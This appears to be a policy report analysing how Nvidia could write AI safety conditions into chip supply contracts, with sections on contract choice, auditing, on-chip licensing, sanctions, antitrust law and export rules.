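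Nvidia has more control over services it runs itself. In its *Cloud Agreement*, Nvidia (2025) prohibits customers from using its cloud service to mine cryptocurrency, distribute malware or develop competing products. It can investigate violations, report them to the authorities and suspend access at any time, sometimes before giving notice. Before Nvidia can terminate the agreement over a fixable breach, the customer has 30 days to fix it, or five if the breach is an unpaid bill. These terms would be useful to copy for a safety condition, but Nvidia can enforce them easily only because it can switch off a customer's account, and it can't do the same to a rack in Microsoft's data center.

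The agreement also bars customers from testing the service's security without Nvidia's approval, and they need further approval to disclose the results. A lab that had to prove to outside testers that its model was safe from theft would therefore need an exception.

### Which conditions had force

| Condition | Purpose | How Nvidia can check | Sanction | Resistance | Result by early December 2026 |
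|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant approval, July 2026 | Spread capacity among smaller AI companies | Rent accounts | Probably no further credit | Cloud companies and Nvidia's own staff | Some deals paused, current terms unknown |
| 51% rule, November 2026 | Limit Chinese use of chips abroad | Unknown | Unknown | Asian cloud companies | Overtaken by stricter rules |
| Shipment halt, November 2026 | Comply with new US export rules | Trade compliance review | No delivery | Concern about delays | In force in four countries, wider extent disputed |
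| Fleet Intelligence, November 2026 | Prevent smuggling | Server data, signal delays and site visits | Reportedly loss of partner status | Limited so far | Requirement announced |
| GeForce clause, 2017 | Probably protect sales of data-center chips | Mostly customers' own plans and advertisements | Loss of the right to use the driver | Researchers | Widely ignored by small companies |
| *Cloud Agreement*, 2025 version | Protect the service and Nvidia's business | Usage records | Suspension or termination | None known | In use |

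The shipment halt was backed by law, which probably explains why server makers obeyed so quickly. Dell would itself risk penalties if it shipped a server without a required license. The law also protects Nvidia's business, because AMD needs a license to export its advanced chips to the same countries. A cloud company can avoid Nvidia's tenant approval by buying from AMD, but it would still be subject to the export rules.

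Tenant approval depended on the credit Nvidia was offering. No known law required the 51% figure. But Nvidia introduced it about two weeks before the Commerce Department announced its own restrictions, when customers could see that Washington was already trying to limit Chinese access. A supplier may find it easier to impose a condition if its customers expect the government to impose a stricter one soon. Similarly, Nvidia chose Fleet Intelligence itself but uses it to help enforce export rules.

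None of these conditions concerned how safely a lab trains or tests a model. An American lab could meet all of them without running any safety tests, and a Chinese lab could lose access to its chips despite excellent safety practices. The *Cloud Agreement* comes closest to addressing safety. It bans malware and requires a separate agreement for "critical applications", which in such licenses usually means uses where a failure could injure someone. Both provisions cover what customers do with the service, and neither requires them to test a model for dangerous abilities.

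Nvidia therefore has some experience finding out where its chips are and who rents them, but no publicly known experience judging a lab's safety tests. Its monitoring might still reveal a large training run that a lab hadn't reported, because thousands of GPUs running together at full power for weeks would probably look different in the server data from GPUs answering users' questions. Nvidia would need the cloud company's consent to use the data that way, and so far it has promoted its monitoring tool as a way to check the location, health and integrity of chips.

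## How to write a safety condition into chip supply

Nvidia usually has no contract with the lab whose behavior a safety condition would have to change. A drafter must therefore first choose which of Nvidia's other contracts to put the condition in, and that choice limits most later drafting decisions.

### Which contract to use

A sales contract takes effect at the best time for a safety condition, before the chips leave the factory. But it is also the furthest from the lab, because every company that resells or rents out the chips has to pass the condition on. Nvidia's *Cloud Agreement* voids any extra terms in purchase orders and invoices, and such clauses are common. If Nvidia's sales contracts contain one too, a safety condition added to a purchase order won't bind anyone, so it has to go into the main agreement.

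A cloud-partner agreement is more direct. Nvidia can sign one even with a neocloud that buys its racks from Dell, and can use what lawyers call a flow-down clause to require the neocloud to put certain terms into every large rental. Nvidia's cloud terms already do something similar by barring customers from providing the service to anyone they know will use it to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The rental contract could also name Nvidia as a third-party beneficiary, which would let Nvidia enforce the lab's promise in court even though it didn't sign the contract. But the agreement matters only to cloud companies that value being Nvidia partners, and Microsoft or Amazon could probably negotiate the clause away.

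In a credit guarantee, the safety condition should be something the lab must do before Nvidia issues the guarantee or extends it to another building, because lenders won't accept a guarantee that can lapse later. A share-purchase agreement has the same timing problem, since Nvidia loses leverage once it has paid. But the lab signs that agreement, so it could agree to give Nvidia a copy of every outside safety report for as long as Nvidia owns the shares. This would be a small burden on the lab, and it would give Nvidia evidence about safety but no way to penalize the lab.

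A software license binds the lab directly, because whoever installs Nvidia's software accepts its terms, and it still applies after the chips are delivered. But it is hard to enforce, because the lab already has a working copy and a lawsuit would take longer than the training run. Nvidia could end a support contract more easily, but a lab with good engineers can probably finish a run without Nvidia's help.

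The partner agreement looks like the best place to start. It would require the neocloud to put the condition in its rental contract with the lab, and Nvidia could offer earlier delivery or new credit in return.

### What to require of the lab

The least demanding requirement is a published safety policy, in which the lab explains which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can check that the policy exists. But the lab writes the policy and can change it the week before a release, so the condition should at least require advance notice of changes.

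Outside testing produces better evidence if the contract specifies how many days the testers get, which abilities they look for, and whether they can test the model without its safety filters. Otherwise a lab could comply by giving them a few hours with the finished product. Labs will agree to be tested more readily than they will agree to make release depend on passing, but testing alone won't stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model.

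A condition could instead cover the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from defense against amateurs to defense against the most capable states. A contract could require a lab to reach a given level by a set date. This suits a chip supplier because part of the protection depends on the hardware and the building, and labs have their own reasons to prevent theft. But the condition is expensive to meet and doesn't restrict what the lab itself does with the model.

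A condition that requires incident reports should define an incident and set a deadline. For example, the lab might have 72 hours to report that someone had copied its weights or that a model had entered a computer without permission. The sanction should be for failing to report, because a lab that would lose chips over the incident itself has a reason to hide it.

Requiring a lab to pause when its model reaches a stated capability could do the most good, but this condition is the hardest to write. The trigger has to be a test result, such as the model breaking into a specified practice network in three of ten attempts without human help. The contract also has to define which work the lab must stop. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell research on safety from research on making models more capable. A ban on capabilities research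 alone would lead to constant disputes, whereas a cloud company can check compliance with a ban on training runs above a certain number of operations. The contract also has to make testing compulsory, or the lab may avoid the pause by not testing for the capability.

A safety condition could borrow wording from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026, and which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A rental contract could make the same promises legally binding,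 and the labs would find it awkward to object to promises they have already made. "Robust internal controls" is too vague for a trigger, but a neocloud can check whether a lab has hired an auditor and whether the auditor has reported to the board.

### Who checks

Nvidia has the engineers to check whether a lab meets a safety condition, but it profits from the lab's training runs and owns shares in several labs. Labs that are designing their own chips wouldn't want to show Nvidia their plans. A cloud company sees the chips running every day, but it depends on the rent that labs pay for them.

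*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes independent private auditors with secure access to non-public information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has nothing to sell and may know about threats that private auditors don't. But it might not want to referee a private contract, and a new government could end its cooperation.

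Dividing the work avoids some of these problems. The auditor would judge the lab's tests and security, the cloud company would measure the lab's computing, and Nvidia would receive only a short certificate of compliance. Nvidia's cloud terms already let each side show the other's confidential information to independent auditors who agree to protect it, so confidentiality needn't prevent this arrangement.

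The idea of using cloud companies this way became prominent in 2023. That year, Egan and Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should require computing providers to identify customers that develop advanced AI, much as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering. Their definition of a provider could include hardware suppliers, such as Nvidia, and companies that train models on their own chips, such as Google.

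Heim and colleagues described four jobs for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024): securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting on violations. They argued that a cloud company can tell large-scale training from running finished models and can measure how much computing each uses, mostly from non-confidential information it already has. Their case study was an executive order that would have led to reports on foreign customers' large training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025, so a contract would have to create any such reporting duty.

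*Beyond Training* (2026) extends customer checks and record keeping to the running of finished models, which often happens at the same cloud companies. It also cites the objection that freely downloadable models make such control partly obsolete, because people can run them in too many places. This is a good objection to controlling use, but a weaker one to controlling the largest training runs, which still need thousands of chips working together.

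Relying on a cloud company's records means trusting the company. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network traffic and processes it for later checks, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The paper does not cover how to find a second cluster that the lab hasn't declared. To find one, the neocloud or auditor would need delivery records from Nvidia and the lab's other suppliers.

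### Checks built into the chips

Checks inside a chip could keep working after Nvidia has delivered it. The main proposals are location checks and limits on use.

Offline licensing is the best-known limit on use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which each chip would receive a budget of operations and count the ones it performed. When the budget ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until a trusted authority renewed its license. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 30-day budget would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations per chip. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the license could also be designed so that the authority could see how the chip was used but could not refuse a renewal.

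RAND has also studied a "fixed set" design, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes as restricting chips' network connections so that nobody can join them into a large cluster. That might help with exports, but it wouldn't suit a frontier lab, which buys chips to build a large cluster.

Some of the necessary parts already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, and describes a proposed licensing circuit with fewer than 40,000 transistors. It also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an update to firmware, the basic software that starts a chip, might add licenses to existing chips, but says this would be very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state.

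Safety conditions may not need such strong protection. A lock that a foreign intelligence service could open might still be enough for an American lab, because a lab that tampered with its chips would be breaking its contract in front of hundreds of employees, any of whom could report it.

Nvidia opposes any built-in way to disable chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that a remote off switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor made users distrust it. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a customer's car.

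The argument is strongest against secret switches, and a lab would know about an operating license before it rented the chips. But disclosing the license doesn't remove the single point of failure. A thief with the key that signs licenses could renew any of them, and an attack on the licensing service could stop thousands of chips at once. Location checks can create the same danger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one design in which a chip restricts itself unless it can confirm its position with a trusted landmark, a computer at a known location. Whoever runs the landmark could disable a particular chip by not answering it. Anonymous requests and landmarks from several countries would reduce the risk.

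Nvidia does accept monitoring software that the user controls. It first described its Fleet Intelligence software as "Opt-In", and made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia now requires neoclouds abroad to use the software, so it has given up the principle that monitoring must be optional, but the software reports on chips and doesn't disable them.

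Nvidia may be able to do more than it admits. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored a bill to require location checks, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster has an interest in the bill and said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. He was also talking about finding smuggled chips, which is much easier than licensing their use.

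### What happens after a breach

The simplest sanction is to delay delivery, which works as long as some chips are still undelivered. Another is to raise the interest rate on credit, which lenders would accept more easily than canceling it. In 2017 the Dutch company Philips agreed to a €1 billion credit line whose interest rate depended on its sustainability rating, and the rate on a chip loan could depend on a safety certificate in the same way. But the effect would be small. On the $950 million loan for 20,000 GPUs in the earlier example, an extra percentage point would cost $9.5 million in the first year, less than 1% of the rent from a full cluster.

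Nvidia could also withdraw its engineers. It shouldn't withhold security updates, since that would make the lab's models easier to steal. Refusing to supply the next generation of chips is a heavier penalty, and Nvidia could impose it whenever a breach occurs, but it would give up a large sale, and the lab would have months to find another supplier. Moving the lab six months back in the queue would be a more believable threat.

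Nvidia's cloud terms allow 30 days to fix most breaches. A lab could complete a third of a 90-day training run in that time, so a safety condition should hold back chips while the lab fixes the problem. Under the same terms, if Nvidia suspends a customer, all fees are due immediately and subscription fees are not refunded. If a rental contract also required the lab to keep paying during a suspension, the neocloud would have less reason to ignore a breach.

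### A breach halfway through delivery

Suppose a lab needs 100,000 chips for 90 days. It rents them through a neocloud, which receives them from Nvidia in four equal lots, and the run is due to start when the last lot arrives. The work comes to 9 million chip-days, so if the run slows in proportion to the missing chips:

length of the run = 9,000,000 chip-days ÷ number of chips

The lab skips a required test after the second lot, and Nvidia withholds the other two. With 50,000 chips the run takes 180 days, so the sanction delays it by at most 90 days. If the lab finds 50,000 equivalent chips elsewhere after 60 days, when a third of the work is done, it needs another 60 days for the rest and finishes only 30 days late.

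| Lots delivered before the breach | Chips | Length of the run | Longest delay | Delay if the lab replaces the missing chips after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 360 days | 270 days | 45 days |
| 2 | 50,000 | 180 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 75,000 | 120 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 4 | 100,000 | 90 days | 0 days | 0 days |

The lab might also start early. If the lots were due a month apart and it began with 50,000 chips as soon as the second lot arrived, it would finish only 30 days after the original date, even without replacements.

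Many labs have other chips they could reassign. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool", and cites one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. If the lab in the example reassigned 25,000 chips from other research on the first day, the delay would fall from 90 days to 30. But the lab would have to postpone that research, and chips in a distant building may not work well in the same training run.

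Withholding chips also slows research in general less than it slows a single run. Gan's model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a lab with half the chips works at 71% of its former speed, and 90 days of research takes 127. A lab short of chips would plausibly drop its least promising experiments first, so its research would slow by less than the cut in chips.

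If the lab skips the test after the fourth lot, it already has all its chips, so withholding future ones doesn't delay this run. Nvidia can threaten the lab's next order, but only the neocloud can stop the current run, by cutting off access. A 30-day cutoff would make the run finish 30 days late. The rent for those chips is $16.2 million a day at $6.75 per GPU-hour, so it matters that the lab keeps paying during the cutoff. If each chip had a 30-day operating license, whoever controlled renewals could stop the run without the neocloud's help.

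A drafter can improve these numbers by putting a test before each lot and making the later lots larger. With lots of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 chips, a lab that breached the condition after the second lot would have only 30,000 chips. Its run would take 300 days, and the maximum delay would be 210 days instead of 90. If the last lot still arrived on the same date, a lab that complied could start its full run on time.

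### How a clause fails

| Failure | Early sign | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague trigger | The lab and the neocloud disagree about whether a past incident would have counted | Use a number or a missing document |
| Checker paid by the seller | The auditor never finds a problem, or results cluster just inside the limit | Let a third party assign and pay the auditor |
| Chips already delivered | Delivery dates move forward but test dates don't | Require a completed test before each lot |
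| Capacity rented elsewhere | The lab pays deposits to other clouds or adapts its software to TPUs | Put the same condition in other clouds' contracts |
| Waiver for a favored customer | A large customer gets a "temporary" extension without a written reason | Let the auditor decide, and tell the other labs |

Elon Musk has described a condition with this kind of vague trigger. In May 2026, SpaceX leased Anthropic a data center with about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release didn't mention this condition, and it was unclear whether the contract did (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*). Euronews (2026) noted that there was no stated threshold for such harm. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, presumed that Musk would decide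 what counted as harm and called the arrangement a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

SpaceX may not need the safety condition. Its stock market filing describes payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, according to Gizmodo. Musk described a shorter commitment of 180 days followed by the same notice period, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. On either account, SpaceX can eventually take the chips back for commercial reasons alone. A safety condition would help only if it worked faster than the notice period, because a lab could complete the example's 90-day run in that time.

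The US export rule of November 2026 has a much better trigger. It applies when a data center provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating based on a chip's speed and the number of bits in each operation. That is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centers together and covers later changes in how customers use the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A safety condition could use the same structure with a far higher threshold. Because linked data centers would count together, a lab couldn't avoid the condition by splitting a training run between two buildings.

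There is good evidence that who pays an auditor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor paid by its client would have even more room to be lenient.

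Waivers are harder to prevent, because a supplier sometimes has a good reason to grant one. Nvidia's cloud terms let it overlook one breach and still enforce the rule against the next. The same wording would protect its legal rights under a safety condition, but a lab that had lost its place in line would still notice if a larger rival got a waiver. If Nvidia wanted to keep the power to grant waivers, it could at least take the decision away from its sales staff and give it to its new chief compliance officer, who Nvidia says will report to the board as well as the chief executive.

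## What competition law allows and what governments could require

Under competition law, a small supplier can turn away almost any customer for almost any reason, but a supplier with most of a market has less freedom. A safety condition that would be routine in another company's contract could therefore get Nvidia sued. The risk depends on the country, on how Nvidia applies the condition, and above all on whether Nvidia acts alone.

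### When a dominant seller may refuse

Section 2 of the US Sherman Act makes it illegal for a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but not by selling a better product. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court said that a private business may choose its customers as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

A lab that skips a safety test is normally Nvidia's customer, not its rival. Refusing it chips doesn't protect Nvidia's position and may even send business to AMD, so a genuine safety condition carries fairly little legal risk under section 2. The risk rises if the condition also penalizes labs for buying from Nvidia's rivals. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), an Ohio newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station, and the Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolize.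 A safety condition that only users of Google's TPUs failed would invite the same accusation, as would one that a lab could meet only by buying Nvidia's own security products.

Nvidia's customers are increasingly also its rivals, though. OpenAI and Anthropic are designing chips, and Nvidia builds AI models. In October 2026 Nvidia was discussing whether to take over Reflection AI, a maker of open models, or invest more in it, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger owner lost because it had given up profitable business to hurt a rival and had no good explanation. A safety condition also means giving up profitable sales, so Nvidia would need to put its explanation in writing before it refused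 anyone.

US antitrust law triples the damages a losing defendant owes. The neocloud in the earlier example lost $181 million in rent during an eight-week delay. If a court accepted the full amount as the neocloud's loss, Nvidia would owe $543 million.

European law is stricter. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and its examples include treating equivalent customers unequally and adding obligations that have no connection with the product. A lab could argue that a requirement to test models before release has no connection with buying chips, and Nvidia could answer that the chips are used to make the models. No court seems to have decided such a case.

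In *United Brands* (1978), a dominant banana supplier had cut off a Danish distributor that took part in a rival's advertising campaign. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant supplier can't stop supplying a long-standing customer whose orders are normal. Nvidia would therefore face less legal risk if it attached a condition to its next generation of chips, with plenty of notice, than if it suddenly held back chips a lab had already ordered.

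The most difficult European precedent for safety conditions is a 1991 court ruling against Hilti, a nail gun maker. Hilti had obstructed sales of other companies' nails for its guns and defended itself by arguing that those nails were unsafe. The court said that Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and that a dominant company shouldn't take it upon itself to eliminate products it considered dangerous. Hilti was shutting out direct competitors, which Nvidia mostly wouldn't be. But Europe has a public authority for AI too, and since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A condition requiring a lab to prove it complied with the Act would be easier to defend than one based on Nvidia's own definition of safety.

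### One published standard or case-by-case approval

Suppose five labs miss the deadline for an outside test and Nvidia delays chips for only one, which has just ordered a large number of Google's TPUs. Nvidia may have had an honest reason, but it would still have to explain why the other four got their chips, and the lab's lawyers would search Nvidia's emails for any mention of Google. If a published rule imposed the same delay on all five and an outside auditor decided who had missed the deadline, Nvidia could defend itself with the delivery records.

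The rule would also have to bind labs in which Nvidia owns shares. Otherwise a lab without Nvidia's money could argue that the condition protects Nvidia's investments. Case-by-case approval, such as the tenant approvals of summer 2026, makes that argument hard to rebut.

A uniform rule can still be unfair in practice, because tests that cost $50 million are a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a startup. Applying the rule only to training runs above a certain size, such as 10²⁶ operations, would spare most small companies. Publishing a rule doesn't make it lawful if Nvidia wrote it to exclude a rival, although publication makes that motive harder to hide.

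### If suppliers agree on a standard

If Nvidia alone imposed a safety condition, a lab could avoid it by moving to Google's TPUs or AMD's chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD could prevent this by agreeing not to supply any lab that fails the same safety test. But that agreement would be more likely to break the law than a condition Nvidia set alone, because it could be an illegal boycott under section 1 of the Sherman Act or Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

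*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) closely resembles this situation. The American Gas Association, whose members included utilities and burner makers, tested gas burners and gave safe ones its seal of approval. Radiant Burners, which couldn't get the seal, alleged that the tests weren't objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. The same problem would arise with chips, because Google would be helping to decide whether Anthropic, a competitor of its Gemini models, could get computing capacity.

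Courts have since been more tolerant of standards when the process is fair. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court denied them antitrust immunity. An independent body would need to write a chip standard, and the suppliers shouldn't have enough votes to control that body.

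A fair process wouldn't make an agreement lawful if its purpose was to slow the race between labs. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding because it believed that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Chip makers that agreed to limit supply because they thought the labs were competing too hard would be relying on much the same argument.

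Suppliers can reduce the antitrust risk by deciding separately whether to adopt safety conditions. If an independent organization publishes a standard and Nvidia adopts it without consulting AMD, AMD is free to adopt it too. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat standards more favorably if they are open to all participants, transparent and voluntary. But if the standard is voluntary, buyers could avoid the conditions by going to a supplier that hasn't adopted it.

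The US government could further protect companies through Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a legal defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Officials would have to argue that testing AI models counts as national defense, which seems plausible for models that can break into computer networks. A safety condition set under such an agreement would no longer be purely private.

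### Official inquiries into Nvidia

Competition authorities have examined Nvidia for years. Most of what is known about their questions comes from anonymous sources, but Nvidia confirmed the broad outline in its annual report of February 2025. It said regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea had requested information about its sales, its "efforts to allocate supply" and its investments in companies that develop AI models.

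The US Justice Department's investigation began under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether Nvidia pressured buyers, according to the Reuters report that Stan summarizes. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials were concerned that Nvidia penalized customers who didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit. Bao's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, adds that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

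If Nvidia did trade allocation for other purchases, it has already used its position in the supply chain to change what customers do. But proof of this would make any later safety condition harder to defend, because customers could describe the condition as a continuation of the same conduct.

The department is also looking at individual deals. It has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control an important way of distributing AI models. Investigators have sent Nvidia a formal request for information about its Groq deal, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. They want to know whether Nvidia chose to take a license and hire Groq's founder, instead of buying the company, to avoid a merger review. Nvidia called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed". The department hasn't published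 any findings on Nvidia's conduct. ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reports a separate subpoena, which concerns export controls, not competition.

In November 2026, the senior Democrats on two congressional committees also began investigating the Trump administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that other congressional inquiries concern Huang's affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy and the suspected diversion of chips to China. These inquiries could produce documents about how Nvidia treats its customers, but its stakes in labs aren't their main subject.

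In December 2024, the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai without conditions. But the Commission said in its decision that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in GPUs for data centers, so Nvidia could hardly rely on denying dominance to avoid Article 102. Reuters reported the same month that the Commission had asked customers and rivals whether Nvidia bundled its products. No formal case over Nvidia's conduct appears to have followed.

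France has gone further. Its competition authority raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and in a 2024 study it warned about dependence on CUDA and raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Stanciuc's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the authority's chief investigator said the inquiry was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling. No decision was public by early December, when the authority helped host a G7 meeting of competition officials in Paris on "key inputs" into AI, announced in Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

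Of the four, only China has announced a finding against Nvidia, and that finding was preliminary. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not to force them to buy GPUs and networking equipment together. In September 2025, China's market regulator said that Nvidia had violated these requirements and the country's antimonopoly law, but did not explain how. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, and by then American export rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. The finding is therefore weak evidence about Nvidia's behavior elsewhere. But it shows that a condition that satisfies one government may expose Nvidia to a penalty from another.

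EU and French law both allow fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. For Nvidia, the maximum would be about $41 billion, based on the revenue analysts expected for its current fiscal year. Authorities usually impose much less.

### Laws that decide who gets chips

Governments can change the order in which a supplier serves its customers without the supplier's consent. US export law already does this, and some versions of it have attached conditions that closely resemble safety conditions.

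The most ambitious was the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. Large cloud companies could have gotten broader access to chips if their data centers met security standards and they kept most of their AI computing capacity in the United States and close allies.

A narrower rule followed in January 2026, after President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Nvidia had to certify that the exports wouldn't delay American orders. It also couldn't ship China more than half the volume of a product that it sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to check the chips' performance before export. A safety certificate for labs could work the same way.

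The proposed GAIN AI Act would have required chip makers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips, a Chinese company orders 40,000 in May and an American company orders 90,000 in June. Under first in, first out, the Chinese company gets all 40,000 and the American company gets 60,000. Under the bill, the American company gets 90,000 and the Chinese company 10,000.

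Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill was meant "to solve a problem that does not exist". Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the bill, which would have put them ahead of foreign buyers.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips. The checks would help the government enforce an allocation decision after the chips are delivered, but the bill wouldn't determine who gets them.

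| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | Dropped by the Trump administration in May 2025 | Opposed it as overreach |
| January 2026 rule on sales to China | Issued, with wider export restrictions added in November 2026 | Had welcomed permission to sell the H200 |
| GAIN AI Act | Left out of the defense bill that Congress passed in December 2025, apparently not enacted since | Opposed it |
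| Chip Security Act | Apparently not enacted | Opposes built-in off switches but requires neoclouds abroad to use its own location software |

All four measures deal with exports, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American companies that train largely in the United States. A rack shipped from a server maker in Texas to a data center in Ohio needs no export license, so the Commerce Department has none to refuse. The Defense Production Act has allowed presidents to put defense orders ahead of others and to allocate materials. Using it to make a lab test its models would probably be challenged in court, and a lasting domestic rule would need a new law.

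### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia has signed several sets of voluntary commitments. In September 2023 it joined a group of companies that promised the White House they would test AI systems before release and protect model weights. It later signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, under which developers define what level of risk is unacceptable and promise not to develop or release a model if they can't keep its risks below that level. In September 2026 it signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

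Nvidia has also published its own framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. It scores a model by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts, and it covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nvidia says it will at first let only essential staff access the weights of a highly capable model.

None of these documents makes the sale of a GPU depend on the buyer's safety practices. The framework covers models that Nvidia develops, and the Seoul commitments cover each signatory's own models, so a lab could ignore both without losing its place in Nvidia's queue for GPUs.

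Nvidia's promises do extend to customers who use its models. A 2025 version of its *Open Model License* automatically ends a user's rights if the user disables a model's safety guardrails without replacing them with similar ones. This small safety condition has a clear trigger and applies to anyone who downloads the model. Nvidia evidently does not object in principle to telling customers how to use AI safely, at least when the model is free and no chip sale is at stake.

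Nvidia has mostly lobbied against new restrictions, including the GAIN AI Act. In December 2025, Huang told reporters that separate AI laws in each state would bring the industry to a halt, and called for a federal standard. Given that position, Nvidia could reasonably support a federal rule on safety testing, but it doesn't appear to have proposed one.

### Public rules or private conditions

The best argument for a public rule is that Nvidia has no mandate to decide which AI models are too dangerous to build. Voters can't remove its board, and a lab that disagrees with its decision can at most sue or find another supplier. A legislature has to debate its rule in public, and courts can check how officials apply it. A law can also cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs at once, without an agreement among competitors. Labs then couldn't avoid the condition by switching to one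 of those chips, and most of the antitrust risk would be removed.

A regulator also doesn't lose $30 billion in gross profit when a lab cancels a gigawatt of chips. But governments have financial motives too. Trump allowed the H200 sales to China on condition that the United States received 25% of the proceeds, which gave the Treasury an interest in approving them.

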